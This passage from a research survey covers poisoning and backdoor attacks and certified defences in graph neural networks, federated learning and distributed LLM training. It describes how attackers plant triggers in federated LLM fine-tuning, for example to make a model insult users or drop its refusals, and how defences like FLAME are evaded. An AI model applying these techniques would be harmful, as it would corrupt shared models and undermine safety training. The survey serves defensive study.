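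On a graph, the attacker also changes which nodes are connected. As in training without a server, the attackers' position can matter more than their share of the network. For example, if all the honest values in a network of a million nodes are +1, five corrupted nodes that can link to any node can turn the average negative at every node with three or fewer neighbours.

The damage also spreads one link further with each layer. Suppose the attacked graph node, A, has an honest neighbour, B, with two other neighbours. After the first layer, A has the value −4, while B and its other neighbours still have +1. In the second layer, B averages −4 with three values of +1 and gets −0.25, although no corrupted graph node is linked to B.

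In *Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Cao, Li and colleagues bounded how much worse an adversarially trained graph network can do on new data than on its training data. Their bound grows exponentially with the number of layers, so this kind of proof guarantees less about deeper networks. Because it is an upper bound, it does not prove that deeper networks are less robust.

### Recovering groups in a corrupted random graph

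The strongest theorems about corrupted graph nodes come from a simpler problem, in which an algorithm is given only the links and must work out which nodes belong together. The usual setting is the stochastic block model, which generates random graphs with hidden groups. The basic version divides n nodes into two equal groups. It links two nodes with probability a/n if they are in the same group, and with a smaller probability b/n if they are in different groups.

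Suppose a is 10,609 and b is 10,000. An average graph node then has about 5,300 neighbours in its own group and 5,000 in the other. Without corruption, the best possible algorithm puts a fraction of roughly e^(−C/2) of the nodes in the wrong group, where C = (√a − √b)². Here C is (103 − 100)² = 9, so the fraction is about 1%.

A common method of community detection makes a rough guess at the groups and then moves each graph node to the group that most of its neighbours belong to. Liu and Moitra (2022), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Community Detection*, showed that corruption can make the second step fail even if the first guess is perfect. In their attack, each corrupted node drops its links and makes the same number of new ones to random members of the opposite group. If 6% of the nodes do this, an average uncorrupted node has about 4,990 neighbours in its own group and 5,320 in the other,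 so the majority vote puts most uncorrupted nodes in the wrong group. Counting links does not identify the corrupted nodes, because each has a normal number.

The attack works once the corrupted share reaches 2(a − b)/(a + b). If a and b grow while C stays the same, this threshold shrinks towards zero, so a graph with more links is easier to attack. In the opening example, extra neighbours made a graph node safer because they all agreed. Here, only 51.5% of an average node's neighbours are in its own group, so a small corrupted share can overturn the majority.

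Liu and Moitra's own algorithm uses the whole graph. It relies on the fact that, in a correct grouping, any sufficiently large set of graph nodes has, in total, more links that agree with the grouping than chance would produce. The algorithm looks for the smallest set of nodes to set aside so that the rest have this property. Most of the nodes it sets aside were in the wrong group, so it switches their labels and repeats the search. The attacker cannot use corrupted nodes to hide a large set of misplaced honest ones, because the property must also hold for sets of only honest nodes, and the attacker does not control the links among them.

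If a share ε of the graph nodes is corrupted, the expected share of mistakes is at most of order ε, plus roughly the e^(−C/2) that is unavoidable even without an attack. The added damage is therefore at most proportional to the number of corrupted graph nodes, even though each can have any number of links. This bound requires that all of the attacker's changes involve corrupted graph nodes. An attacker who could alter 6% of the links anywhere in the example could make the graph statistically identical to one with no groups, and then no algorithm could recover anything.

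Later work extended these guarantees to graphs with weaker signals. Suppose the average graph node has d links, and two nodes are linked with probability (1 + s)d/n if they are in the same group and (1 − s)d/n if they are not. Better-than-chance recovery is then possible only if s²d is above 1, a limit called the Kesten–Stigum threshold. With 100 links per node, the threshold corresponds to 55 links inside the group and 45 outside. Algorithms that reach the threshold on clean graphs can fail after a very small number of links are altered. *Reaching Kesten-Stigum Threshold in the Stochastic Block Model under Node Corruptions* (Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first efficient algorithm that works at any fixed distance above the threshold while a constant fraction of nodes is corrupt. The tolerable fraction has to shrink as the signal approaches the threshold.

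The result for more than two groups used to be much weaker. For k groups, Liu and Moitra's algorithm required s²d to be at least k¹⁰², so three groups would need more than 10⁴⁸ links per node. Ding, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Rate-optimal community detection near the KS threshold via node-robust algorithms*, reduced the requirement to a constant times k² log k, which is close to the threshold of k². They made the majority vote robust, used it to split the graph in two repeatedly until there were k groups, and then corrected the remaining mistakes with votes between pairs of groups.

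These theorems describe what happens as graphs grow very large. The 2025 theorem assumes that the number of groups, k, is at most n^0.001, so a graph with three groups must have more than 10⁴⁷⁷ nodes. Mathematicians often choose such constants for convenience, and the algorithm may work on much smaller graphs, but the theorem does not prove this.

### Finding the corrupted graph nodes

Real networks do not follow the block model. In *Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2026) make no assumption about how the honest graph arose. Their attacker adds up to as many fake nodes as there are honest ones, links them to one another in any pattern, and connects them to at most b honest nodes. In a social network, creating fake accounts is easy but getting real people to accept them as friends is harder, so b limits only the number of real people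 who accept.

Links alone can't solve this problem, because the attacker could build an exact copy of the honest graph, making it impossible to tell from the structure which half is fake. Bressan and colleagues therefore let the algorithm check whether individual nodes are fake and always get a correct answer, as a company might by having staff investigate an account. Investigations are expensive, so the aim is to check as few nodes as possible.

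The algorithm first checks a random sample of nodes. If fakes are rare enough, it can return an empty list without exceeding the permitted error. Otherwise it has to search for large sets that few outside nodes link to. The fakes form such a set, because at most b honest nodes link to them. If γ is the permitted error as a share of the whole graph, the algorithm needs roughly b/γ questions, ignoring logarithms and constants. For an attacker with 200 honest contacts and a permitted error of 10%, that is about 2,000 questions, whether the network has a million members or a billion.

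The guarantee holds only if no large part of the honest graph has a similarly small frontier. A remote town whose residents mostly know one another may look just like a cluster of fakes. The smallest frontier of any large honest set must exceed b by a factor of at least 1/γ⁶, again ignoring logarithms and constants. For a permitted error of 10%, this factor is a million, so if an attacker has 200 contacts, every large honest set would need a frontier of at least 200 million people. The theorem identifies what makes fakes hard to find, but its guarantee would cover few real networks unless the omitted constants are very favourable.

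Earlier research on fake accounts limited the number of links between fake and honest accounts, and often assumed that the honest network had no bottlenecks at any scale. Bressan and colleagues limit only the number of honest accounts linked to fakes, which allows a stronger attacker. They also assume less about the honest network, which can contain small isolated clusters.

None of these results is about a trained GNN. The algorithms have no learned parameters and do not use features, and most examine the whole graph at once. Liu and Moitra's attack on majority voting is the closest to the GNN setting, because a GNN with a few layers also labels each graph node based on its surroundings. Unlike a majority vote, however, a GNN can rely on a graph node's own features when its links are misleading.

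### Certificates for changes at test time

Proofs about trained GNNs are usually robustness certificates. A certificate proves that no manipulation within a stated limit can change one particular prediction, but it does not show that the prediction is correct.

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, developed the first certificates for these networks. They considered features that are either 0 or 1, such as whether a word appears in a paper. The attacker may flip up to Q features in total across the neighbourhood that affects a prediction, and at most 1% of the features of any one node, but cannot change the links.

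The certificate concerns the margin, which is the model's score for the predicted class minus its score for another class. If the smallest margin the attacker can produce is above zero for every other class, the prediction is safe. Checking every possible attack is infeasible. In Cora-ML, for example, each paper has 2,879 features, so there are more than 10³² ways to switch 12 features of a single paper.

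Zügner and Günnemann instead calculate a number that the margin can't fall below. The exact minimum is hard to find because each unit inside the network passes on positive inputs unchanged but replaces negative ones with zero. They use convex relaxation, which replaces this rule with a looser one that is easier to optimise over. Suppose the attacker can move a unit's input anywhere between −1 and 3. For an input of 1, the true output is 1, but the looser rule allows anything from 1 to 1.5. The upper limit lies on a straight line between the outputs at the two ends of the range, 0 and 3. Because the looser rule allows every output the real network can produce, the smallest margin under it is never above the true smallest margin. If it is positive, the prediction is safe.

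They also used the calculation in training, adding a penalty whenever this guaranteed margin was too small. The table shows the results with Q = 12. Accuracy is measured on the nodes whose labels were withheld from the model.

| Dataset | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, robust training | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 54% | 91% | 83% | 83% |
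| CiteSeer | 17% | 76% | 67% | 68% |
| PubMed | 15% | 63% | 86% | 86% |

Robust training barely reduced accuracy on unlabelled graph nodes, though on PubMed accuracy on the labelled ones fell from 99% to 90%. The most robust nodes had a medium number of neighbours, because each neighbour has a large influence when there are few, and an attacker has more places to make changes when there are many. On Cora-ML, almost every node that could withstand 50 changes had a neighbourhood in which the model assigned at least 80% of the members to the same class.

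Randomized smoothing, which researchers began applying to graphs around 2020, can also cover changed links and works with any model. The defender makes many random copies of the graph, classifies a node in each, and returns the most common answer. Suppose each copy omits every link with probability 0.9, and the model answers "biology" in 80% of the copies. If an attacker adds one link, 90% of the copies will omit it, and those copies are like copies of the clean graph. At least 0.9 × 80% = 72% of the answers are therefore still "biology". With four added links the guaranteed share is 52%, still a majority, but with five it is 47%, so the certificate covers up to four added links.

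A drawback is that the model has only a tenth of the links to work with. The defender also has to estimate the 80% from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes this probabilistic guarantee as a weakness of smoothing, including the versions that handle poisoning by treating training and prediction as a single calculation.

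### Certificates against poisoned training graphs

Li and colleagues removed the element of chance with PGNNCert, which uses a fixed formula to assign each link in the training graph to one of, say, 60 subgraphs. It trains a separate model on each subgraph and has the models vote. Adding or deleting a link then affects only one model. If 45 models vote for one class and 15 for another, an attacker has to change at least 15 votes to produce a tie. The number of changes such a certificate covers can never exceed half the number of models, much as no aggregation rule can tolerate corruption in more than half of the devices.

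A corrupted graph node with 100 links could still affect all 60 models. Li and colleagues' second version prevents this by treating each link as two one-way connections and placing all of a graph node's outgoing connections in the same subgraph. A corrupted graph node then sends information to only one model, however many links it has, so the five in the opening example could change at most five votes. However, altering an ordinary link can now affect two models.

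The certificates covered up to 25 changes for node classification and up to 30 for graph classification. On Cora-ML, with 60 models of the second kind, the certified accuracy at 25 changes was 58.8%, which is the share of test nodes that the vote classified correctly and for which the certificate held. Accuracy without an attack was 68%, compared with 73% for a single GNN trained on the whole graph. On PubMed, voting gave 83% or 85%, depending on the version, compared with 86% for the single GNN. On CiteSeer, voting was one percentage point more accurate than the single GNN. In tests with injected graph nodes, the second version certified more predictions than every smoothing method in the comparison.

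In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared PGNNCert with a much simpler defence, a model that ignores links. Changes to the links cannot affect this model, which was 74% accurate on Cora-ML. They reran the second version of PGNNCert on the same data, and it was less accurate than the simpler model on every dataset. A guarantee about links has little value if ignoring them gives a stronger guarantee and better accuracy. Gosch and colleagues also dispute the claim that PGNNCert's guarantee covers altered features when classifying graph nodes. Every subgraph contains all the nodes with their features, so one altered feature could affect every model.

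Dividing the data works much better for images than for graphs. Earlier researchers split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 among 1,000 models and certified 50% accuracy against 392 false labels. Cora-ML has only 843 training labels in Gosch and colleagues' set-up. Splitting them among 80 models leaves each with about ten labels for seven classes, and the accuracy of the vote drops to about 40%. Each subgraph also has fewer links, and with more than about 30 subgraphs, the vote does worse than the model that ignores links.

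Gosch and colleagues have each model fill in the labels and links it lacks. A model first spreads its few labels along the links to nearby nodes, then trains on the result and uses its most confident predictions as further labels. It also adds artificial links between nodes that it confidently places in the same class. Each model does this using only its own share of the potentially poisoned data, so one false label or altered link still affects only one vote.

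This allowed them to use 80 models against false labels and 800 against altered links, so the certificates can cover at most 40 labels and 400 links. Accuracy without an attack returned to about 80% for the label certificate and 76% for the link certificate, but was about 67% for a certificate that covered both. On the smaller datasets, the combined certificate could use only around ten models and certified hardly anything against even one change.

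Even a good link certificate has limited use, because links sometimes add little or no accuracy. On Cora-ML a standard GNN reached 79% with the whole graph, only five points above the model that ignored links. On CiteSeer the same GNN was less accurate than that model, at 67% compared with 70%. The method also depends on most links joining nodes of the same class. In tests on artificial graphs, it began to help when about 60% of links did so and worked well when more than 70% did. Adding artificial links was too slow for a citation graph with 169,343 papers, though the label certificate worked there.

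A different approach keeps the training data together. When a neural network is extremely wide, a formula called the neural tangent kernel describes the outcome of training, so a defender can calculate how poisoned data would change a prediction without retraining the model. Gosch, Sabanayagam and others used this in 2025 to certify predictions against poisoned features, and a related paper the same year extended the method to false labels. The label version uses exact optimisation to search for the worst possible set of false labels, which is too slow for more than one or two hundred training labels. The result is exact only for networks of infinite width.

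Gosch and colleagues compared this voting certificate for labels with their own kernel certificate on a version of Cora-ML with two classes. With 5% of the labels false, the kernel method certified 68.7% of predictions as correct and safe, and the voting method 66.5%. The voting result had a standard deviation of almost 18 points, so this comparison does not favour either method. With 10% false, both figures fell by about half, to 32.6% for the kernel method and 36.2% for the voting method.

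### Predictions without a certificate

A prediction without a certificate may be unsafe, or it may be safe but the method of proof too cautious to show it. Zügner and Günnemann could tell which in many cases, because their calculation also produces a specific set of changes that they could try on the real model. If the prediction changed, it was unsafe. With ordinary training and 12 changes, they proved that predictions were unsafe for two thirds of the graph nodes in CiteSeer and a quarter of those in Cora-ML. For any number of changes they considered, at most 30% of graph nodes remained undecided.

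The voting methods have no equivalent test, so it is unclear how conservative their certificates are. Li and colleagues ran Metattack, an established poisoning attack, against PGNNCert on Cora-ML with 40 changes, when the certificate covered 25. Accuracy fell only from 67.5% to 66.1%. Gosch and colleagues also found that an attack designed against a single GNN did little damage to their 800 models.

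Both results suggest that many uncertified predictions are safe in practice, but the second attack was not adaptive. The usual attack methods find the most damaging change by tracing each change's effect through training. Gosch and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to do this when the graph is divided at random and hundreds of separate models are trained.

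## Experiments with malicious devices in federated learning

Theorems about corrupted devices bound the damage any attack can do, but usually only up to an unspecified constant factor. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that such a bound does not distinguish an error from one 100 times as large. Experiments instead measure how much accuracy a particular model loses under a particular attack.

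### Simulated devices

Researchers usually simulate a server and its devices, divide a standard dataset among the devices and make a chosen share of them malicious. They train the model with and without the attack and compare the results. Most of the simulations below have between 10 and 100 devices.

Simulation lets researchers change one condition at a time, such as the aggregation rule, the number of attackers or how much the devices' data differ. A common way to make the data differ is to give each device a random mix of classes, so that one holds mostly images of cats and trucks and another mostly images of frogs.

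The experiments assume that the attacker already controls the malicious devices, often a fifth of the total or more, which critics consider unrealistic. In most of the simulations, every device also takes part in every round, and many of the attackers can see the honest devices' updates. The results show how much damage an attacker could do under these conditions, but not whether anyone could achieve them.

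### Small shifts in every round

Early attacks on robust aggregation rules used extreme values, which these rules are good at filtering out. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) instead kept every malicious update within the natural spread of the honest ones.

Suppose five honest devices send 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and four attackers all send 0.7. The median of the nine values is 0.7, although the average of the honest values is 1.0. The attackers' value does not look suspicious, because one honest device sent a lower one. An error of 0.3 may do little harm once, but the attackers can repeat it in every round and for every parameter.

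To choose the size of the shift, the attackers need the average and spread of the honest updates, which they can estimate from the data on the devices they control if all the devices' data come from the same source. They don't need to see any honest update or know which aggregation rule the server uses.

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack with 51 devices. Their small network reached 59.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack. When about 20% of the devices shifted every parameter by one standard deviation, the model lost 66% of its accuracy with Krum, which left it at about 20%. It lost 45% with the trimmed mean and 52% with Bulyan, a rule that uses Krum to draw up a shortlist and then trims it. With Krum, the model lost a third of its accuracy even when only 5% of the devices were malicious.

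Plain averaging did best, with a loss of 28%. Averaging dilutes the malicious shift among the honest updates, whereas Krum selects a single update, which can carry the whole shift. On MNIST, for instance, 24% of the devices shifted their updates by 1.5 standard deviations, which moved the average by only 0.36 standard deviations. However, averaging offers no protection against extreme values.

### Reversing the direction of training

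*Fall of Empires*, also from 2019, attacked the direction of the combined update. Training makes progress only if that update points in broadly the same direction as the true gradient, meaning their inner product is positive. An aggregation rule can keep its error small and still fail to meet this condition when the gradient is small. The attackers send reversed copies of the average honest update, scaled to suit the rule.

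Reversed updates are effective against the median when they are large and against Krum when they are small. Suppose six honest devices send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average about 0.22, and three attackers each send −0.1. Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, then selects the update with the lowest score. Each attacker's update scores 0.0244, because it is identical to the other two and close to the two smallest honest updates. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, so Krum selects −0.1 and the model moves in the wrong direction.

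The experiments used 25 devices and CIFAR-10. With 12 attackers, training with the median failed whenever they sent reversed updates, and it stalled even when they sent only zeros. With 11 attackers, Krum failed against reversed updates no larger than the average honest update but withstood ones ten times that size. Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum only against large reversed updates, which explains why they found no problem. These are severe tests because both attacker shares are close to the limit of one half.

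Fang and colleagues treated the choice of malicious updates as an optimisation problem. In each round, their attackers look for the updates that move the shared model as far as possible against the direction it would otherwise have taken. If they know the aggregation rule, they also ensure that it will accept those updates. On MNIST, the attack raised the error rate of a network trained with Krum from 11% to 75%. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) cite this work for their estimate that a successful attack usually requires about 20% of the devices to be malicious.

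In the strongest attack, the attackers know every honest device's data and updates, which Fang and colleagues regard as an upper limit on the threat. In a weaker version, they know only what is on their own devices. Attacks built for one aggregation rule also did some damage to others, so attackers who don't know which rule is in use can guess one.

Attackers had little success against the same rules when they poisoned training data, whether by swapping labels or by optimising the data. This is consistent with the equivalence Farhadkhani and colleagues later proved for ordinary averaging.

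Fang and colleagues also tried two defences that check each update on a validation dataset held by the server. One discards updates that raise the model's error rate, and the other discards those that raise its loss. The loss-based defence worked better. It stopped the attack designed for the trimmed mean, but not the one designed for Krum.

### Replacing the shared model

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the model to stay accurate so that nobody looks for a problem. Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this attack on federated learning in 2018. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark, that the attacker trains a model that contains the backdoor but otherwise resembles a normal one. The attacker then enlarges the update enough to cancel the effect of averaging, which means multiplying it by ten if there are ten equally weighted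 devices. If the honest updates are small, the shared model becomes almost identical to the attacker's.

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) proposed a defense called norm clipping, in which the server shrinks any update above a set size before averaging. Its experiments indicated that clipping could suppress backdoors without reducing overall performance.

*Attack of the Tails* (2020) showed that attackers can backdoor federated learning while keeping their updates within the clipping limit. They choose unusual inputs for the backdoor. Against a model trained on MNIST, for example, they can use digits from historical Swedish documents, which have more varied handwriting and more visual noise. Few honest devices hold such images, so honest training does little to correct how the model classifies them.

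Later results favour the 2020 paper. Zhang and colleagues tested clipping against six backdoor attacks and one attack that swaps labels. The average attack success rate was 75.6% with clipping and 76.7% with plain averaging on MNIST, and 54.5% and 57.9% on CIFAR-10. A tighter limit might have lowered these rates further, but it would also have restricted honest devices' updates, and clipping can't stop an attack that works with updates of normal size.

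Baruch and colleagues had already shown that such attacks exist. In their backdoor experiments, 12 of 51 devices trained the model to give a chosen answer whenever a bright square appeared in the corner of an image, while keeping their updates within 0.2 standard deviations of the average honest update. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 95% of images with Krum, 84% with Bulyan and 81% with the trimmed mean, but only 7% with plain averaging. Accuracy on normal images fell by between 4 and 8 percentage points under the three robust rules. Plain averaging was not safer in general, because a larger shift on MNIST gave the backdoor a 100% success rate against it.

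### How long a backdoor lasts

A backdoor usually fades once the attackers leave, as Vassilev and colleagues observed, because honest devices keep changing the parameters that produce it. Most of the change in honest updates is concentrated in a small share of the parameters. Neurotoxin, an attack from 2022, alters only the parameters that honest devices rarely change, so later training is less likely to overwrite the backdoor.

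Zhang and colleagues included Neurotoxin in their benchmark, where it was less successful than simpler attacks. Across all the defences, its average success rate was 52% on MNIST and 26% on CIFAR-10. BadNets, which only adds a trigger to some training images and changes their labels, reached 73% and 74%. But every device took part in every round, so the attackers could keep renewing their backdoors. The results therefore provide little evidence about which backdoor would last longer after the attackers left.

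### Fifteen attacks against 17 defences

Most researchers test their proposed defences against a few attacks of their own choosing, under conditions that differ between papers. Zhang and colleagues built FLPoison to compare defences under the same conditions. They ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with similar and dissimilar data across devices. They also compared devices that report after every training step with devices that train for longer between reports. In total, they tested 2,040 combinations. In some settings 24 of 50 devices were malicious, and in others 4 of 20.

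Three of the more successful defences work differently from the rules described so far:

- FLTrust requires the server to have a small clean dataset. The server calculates its own update from these data, ignores any update that points the opposite way, and gives the others more weight the more closely they agree with its own.
- DnC finds the direction in which the updates differ most and removes the ones that lie furthest along it.
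- FLAME groups updates by direction, discards those outside the main group, clips the rest to the median size and adds random noise.

The table shows average results for these and several older defences. Multi-Krum averages the updates with the best Krum scores. The accuracy columns cover eight attacks that aim to lower accuracy, and the success columns cover the seven that aim to cause specific wrong answers. Without an attack, accuracy averaged 95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10.

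| Defence | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Bucketing | 38.5% | 41.1% | 81.2% | 63.1% |
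| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |

FLTrust protected accuracy best on both datasets, but it failed to stop nearly half of the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. Krum and Multi-Krum were the best at stopping targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST they protected accuracy less well than plain averaging. FLAME was reasonably good at both protecting accuracy and stopping targeted attacks.

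Some of the worst results come from settings that the theorems don't cover. Krum's guarantee requires more than 50 devices if 24 are malicious. Zhang and colleagues combined Krum with bucketing, which can make the guarantee inapplicable even with four attackers among 20 devices, because each attacker can corrupt a whole group.

Crude attacks often did more damage than sophisticated ones. Sending random noise reduced the average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71% to 50%, while the attack from *A Little Is Enough* reduced it only to 70%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak result to the formula that sets how far attackers shift each parameter. In their version, 24 attackers among 50 devices can shift it by about 1.4 standard deviations, but four among 20 can shift it by only about 0.16. Baruch and colleagues had used a full standard deviation on CIFAR-10 with a similar share of attackers, so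 the measured damage from the same attack can depend heavily on this one setting.

Accuracy was much harder to protect when devices held different data. On MNIST, with devices that reported after every step, average accuracy under the attack from *A Little Is Enough* was 89% when the devices held similar data and 32% when they did not. Without an attack, the difference in data reduced accuracy only from 97% to 94%. As the theorems predict, the same difference also reduced accuracy under attack with FLAME, from 94% to 55%, and with DnC, from 95% to 66%. With FLTrust, which compares updates with the server's own, accuracy fell only from 95% to 88%.

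The number of attackers had less effect on the best defences. In a separate test on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues raised the malicious share from 10% to 48%. Accuracy fell by about 35% with Krum and 20% with FLAME, but by only about 1% with FLTrust and DnC. But removing outliers can be slow. On a small digit-recognition network, DnC took 735 times as long as plain averaging.

These rankings apply to 15 published attacks, most of them designed without knowledge of the newer defences. A defence that ranks highly could still fail against an adaptive attack, as Nasr and colleagues found with defences for language models.

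### Attackers who do not communicate

In many of these attacks, the malicious devices share information and agree on an update. Mouri and colleagues argue that this is hard to sustain, because an attacker would have to coordinate 200,000 phones to control 20% of a network of a million. Traffic between the phones might also reveal the attack. In *XFED* they tested whether devices infected with the same malware could do comparable damage without communicating with each other.

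Each malicious device has access only to its own data and the shared models the server has sent it. It calculates an honest update and then moves it in the opposite direction. It bases the size of this move on how much the shared model has changed from round to round, which gives a rough estimate of the size of honest updates. Because the devices all follow the same instructions, they can all hinder training without coordinating.

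With 20% of the devices malicious, the stronger of two versions of the attack reduced accuracy on MNIST by 81 percentage points under plain averaging. FLAME, which had been one of the most reliable defences in FLPoison, barely helped, and accuracy still fell from 93% to 14%. Mouri and colleagues did not design the attack for FLAME or any other defence, so a new attack can overturn a benchmark ranking even if it is not tailored to the defence. In their tests on MNIST, 5% malicious devices were enough to break FLAME and four other defences.

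Older rules did better here. The median and Multi-Krum each lost about 12 points on MNIST, but 26 and 22 points on CIFAR-10. FLTrust again did best, losing 7 and 9 points. The attack also worked in a simulation of 50,000 devices where the server picked 500 at random each round, a setup much closer to a real network of phones.

The success of FLTrust in both studies suggests that a small amount of trusted data helps more than a better way of comparing updates. Mouri and colleagues object that federated learning exists so that the server doesn't have to hold clients' data, although some operators could collect a small dataset another way. The trusted data must also resemble the data on the devices. When Mouri and colleagues made the mix of classes in the trusted data more uneven, accuracy on a dataset of customer purchases fell from 74% to 62%.

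### Fine-tuning language models together

Organisations that can't share their documents, such as hospitals, can use federated learning to fine-tune a language model together. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors in this setting. They simulated ten participants who fine-tuned a Llama, a Qwen and a Mistral model, each with about seven billion parameters. The participants used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. For the Llama model, they trained 17 million parameters instead of 6.7 billion.

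Up to four of the ten participants were malicious. They added a trigger to half of their training examples and changed the answers, for instance so that the model would insult the user whenever the trigger appeared. They also multiplied their updates by 1.2. Doubling the updates instead made the model repeat "2024" endlessly, and Bagdasaryan's method, model replacement, would require a far larger factor. The method therefore doesn't carry over easily to language models.

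The table shows how often five backdoors worked under plain averaging with one, two or three malicious participants.

| Trigger | One of ten | Two of ten | Three of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A code word | 13% | 15% | 73% |
| Three phrases that must appear together | 37% | 24% | 62% |
| Any one of three phrases | 0% | 2% | 20% |
| A statement that the year is 2024 | 0% | 2% | 31% |
| A phrase that sets the topic | 0% | 36% | 4% |

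The average success rate rose from 10% to 16% and then to 38%. The code word had the largest increase of the five, from 13% to 73%, while one backdoor became much less effective when a third attacker joined. Chen and colleagues tested each backdoor on only about 100 prompts and describe the attacks as unstable, so the individual figures are weak evidence. The overall increase is more credible, particularly because average success also rose, from 28% to 75%, when they increased the poisoned share of each attacker's data from 20% to 80%.

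Although these figures look more reassuring, they cannot be compared directly with the experiment of Souly and colleagues, in which 250 documents were enough regardless of model size. In federated fine-tuning, the server averages each malicious update with honest ones in every round, and training in these experiments lasted at most 20 rounds.

FLAME also failed in this setting. With the Llama model and the insult backdoor, attack success rates were between 49% and 88%, about the same as with plain averaging. FLAME flagged fewer than a fifth of the malicious participants and about half of the honest ones. It treats the largest group of similar updates as honest. But the honest participants' updates varied widely because their data differed, while the attackers' updates were similar because they were all training the model to behave the same way.

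Chen and colleagues' proposed defence, FedGraph, uses this similarity. The server links any two participants whose updates point in nearly the same direction, describes each participant by its position in the resulting network, and excludes those whose positions are unusual. In the main tests on the Llama model, it caught 95.5% of the attackers, wrongly excluded 2.3% of the honest participants and reduced the success of the insult backdoors to zero.

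FedGraph was much less reliable with fewer attackers. When only one participant was malicious, it caught the attacker 30% to 40% of the time, although the backdoors rarely worked anyway. With three attackers and the trigger about the year, it caught only 17% of them, and the backdoor worked 34% of the time, slightly more often than without the defence. Chen and colleagues considered attackers who try to hide by using fewer participants or less poisoned data, but did not test attackers who deliberately make their updates differ from one another, which is the natural way to evade a defence based on similarity.

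The results also may not carry over to a model that participants have fine-tuned successfully, because the models in these experiments performed very poorly. Chen and colleagues report perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. It was above 250,000 with plain averaging and 353 with FedGraph, and even 353 is very poor for models of this size.

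One group of attacks aimed to undo safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The malicious participants trained the model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, while honest participants trained it to refuse. Under plain averaging, the Llama model complied with 43% to 57% of harmful requests with the trigger and 40% to 47% of those without it, so the attack had mostly weakened the model's refusals in general.

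The malicious participants probably caused this, rather than fine-tuning itself, because FedGraph reduced compliance without the trigger to 1% or less. The Qwen and Mistral models also complied about as often without the trigger as with it. An operator could detect this kind of damage by testing the finished model on ordinary harmful requests, whereas the insult backdoors almost never activated in the Llama model without the trigger.

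## Experiments on training language models across untrusted machines

Each participant in Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments held a complete model. Many volunteers' machines are too small to hold one, so some projects use pipeline parallelism, which gives each machine only a few layers. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes this way of training over the internet as well established, and at least one public run has used it.

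Aggregation rules, such as the median or trimmed mean, protect the step that combines many updates into one. Machines in a pipeline also send activations, the numbers a layer outputs for a piece of text, forward to the next machine. They send back activation gradients, which show how the loss would change if the activations changed. No step combines these signals, so aggregation rules cannot protect them.

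### One batch through four machines

Suppose four machines each hold a quarter of a model's layers, and an attacker controls the third. In the diagram, a₁ to a₃ are activations, g₃ to g₁ are activation gradients, and an asterisk marks a wrong value.

```
forward:   text → [1] → a₁  → [2] → a₂  → [3, corrupted] → a₃* → [4] → loss*
backward:         [1] ← g₁* ← [2] ← g₂* ← [3, corrupted] ← g₃* ← [4] ← loss*
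```

Machine 4 calculates correctly, but from the wrong input, so its loss and the gradient it sends back are wrong too. The attacker can then alter the gradient for machine 2, which passes the error on to machine 1. All four machines update their parameters using wrong values, although three of them are honest. From the next batch onwards, even a₁ is affected.

Lu, Dai and colleagues explained in *Position* (2024) that the honest machines have nothing to compare these values with. Larger systems run several copies of each stage, but the copies process different text, so their activations should differ even if every copy is honest.

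Machines that share updates to the same layers can compare them more directly. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), neighbouring machines detect backdoors jointly. Without a defence, the backdoor succeeded 48% to 63% of the time on the attacker's direct neighbours.

### Repeating the previous machine's work

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, splitting each across six machines. One machine in the middle sent either wrong activations forward or wrong gradients back, to keep the model from learning. With a GPT-2 model of 1.5 billion parameters and an attack rate of 70%, perplexity on web text rose from 53 to 3,226 under the forward attack and to 2,065 under the backward attack.

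At an attack rate of 30%, some models did better than those trained without an attack. For example, a 350-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 25 on Wikipedia text, compared with 30 without the attack. Lu and colleagues suspect that the unattacked models had overfitted, or learned their training text too closely. The unattacked models are therefore a poor baseline, and only very large differences are convincing.

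The proposed defence also gives each machine a copy of the previous machine's layers. Each machine repeats the previous machine's calculation and raises an alarm if the result differs. The machine two places back sends its output directly, so the one in between can't misreport what it received. A trusted central server can then narrow the source of the mismatch to two machines and skip both for that batch.

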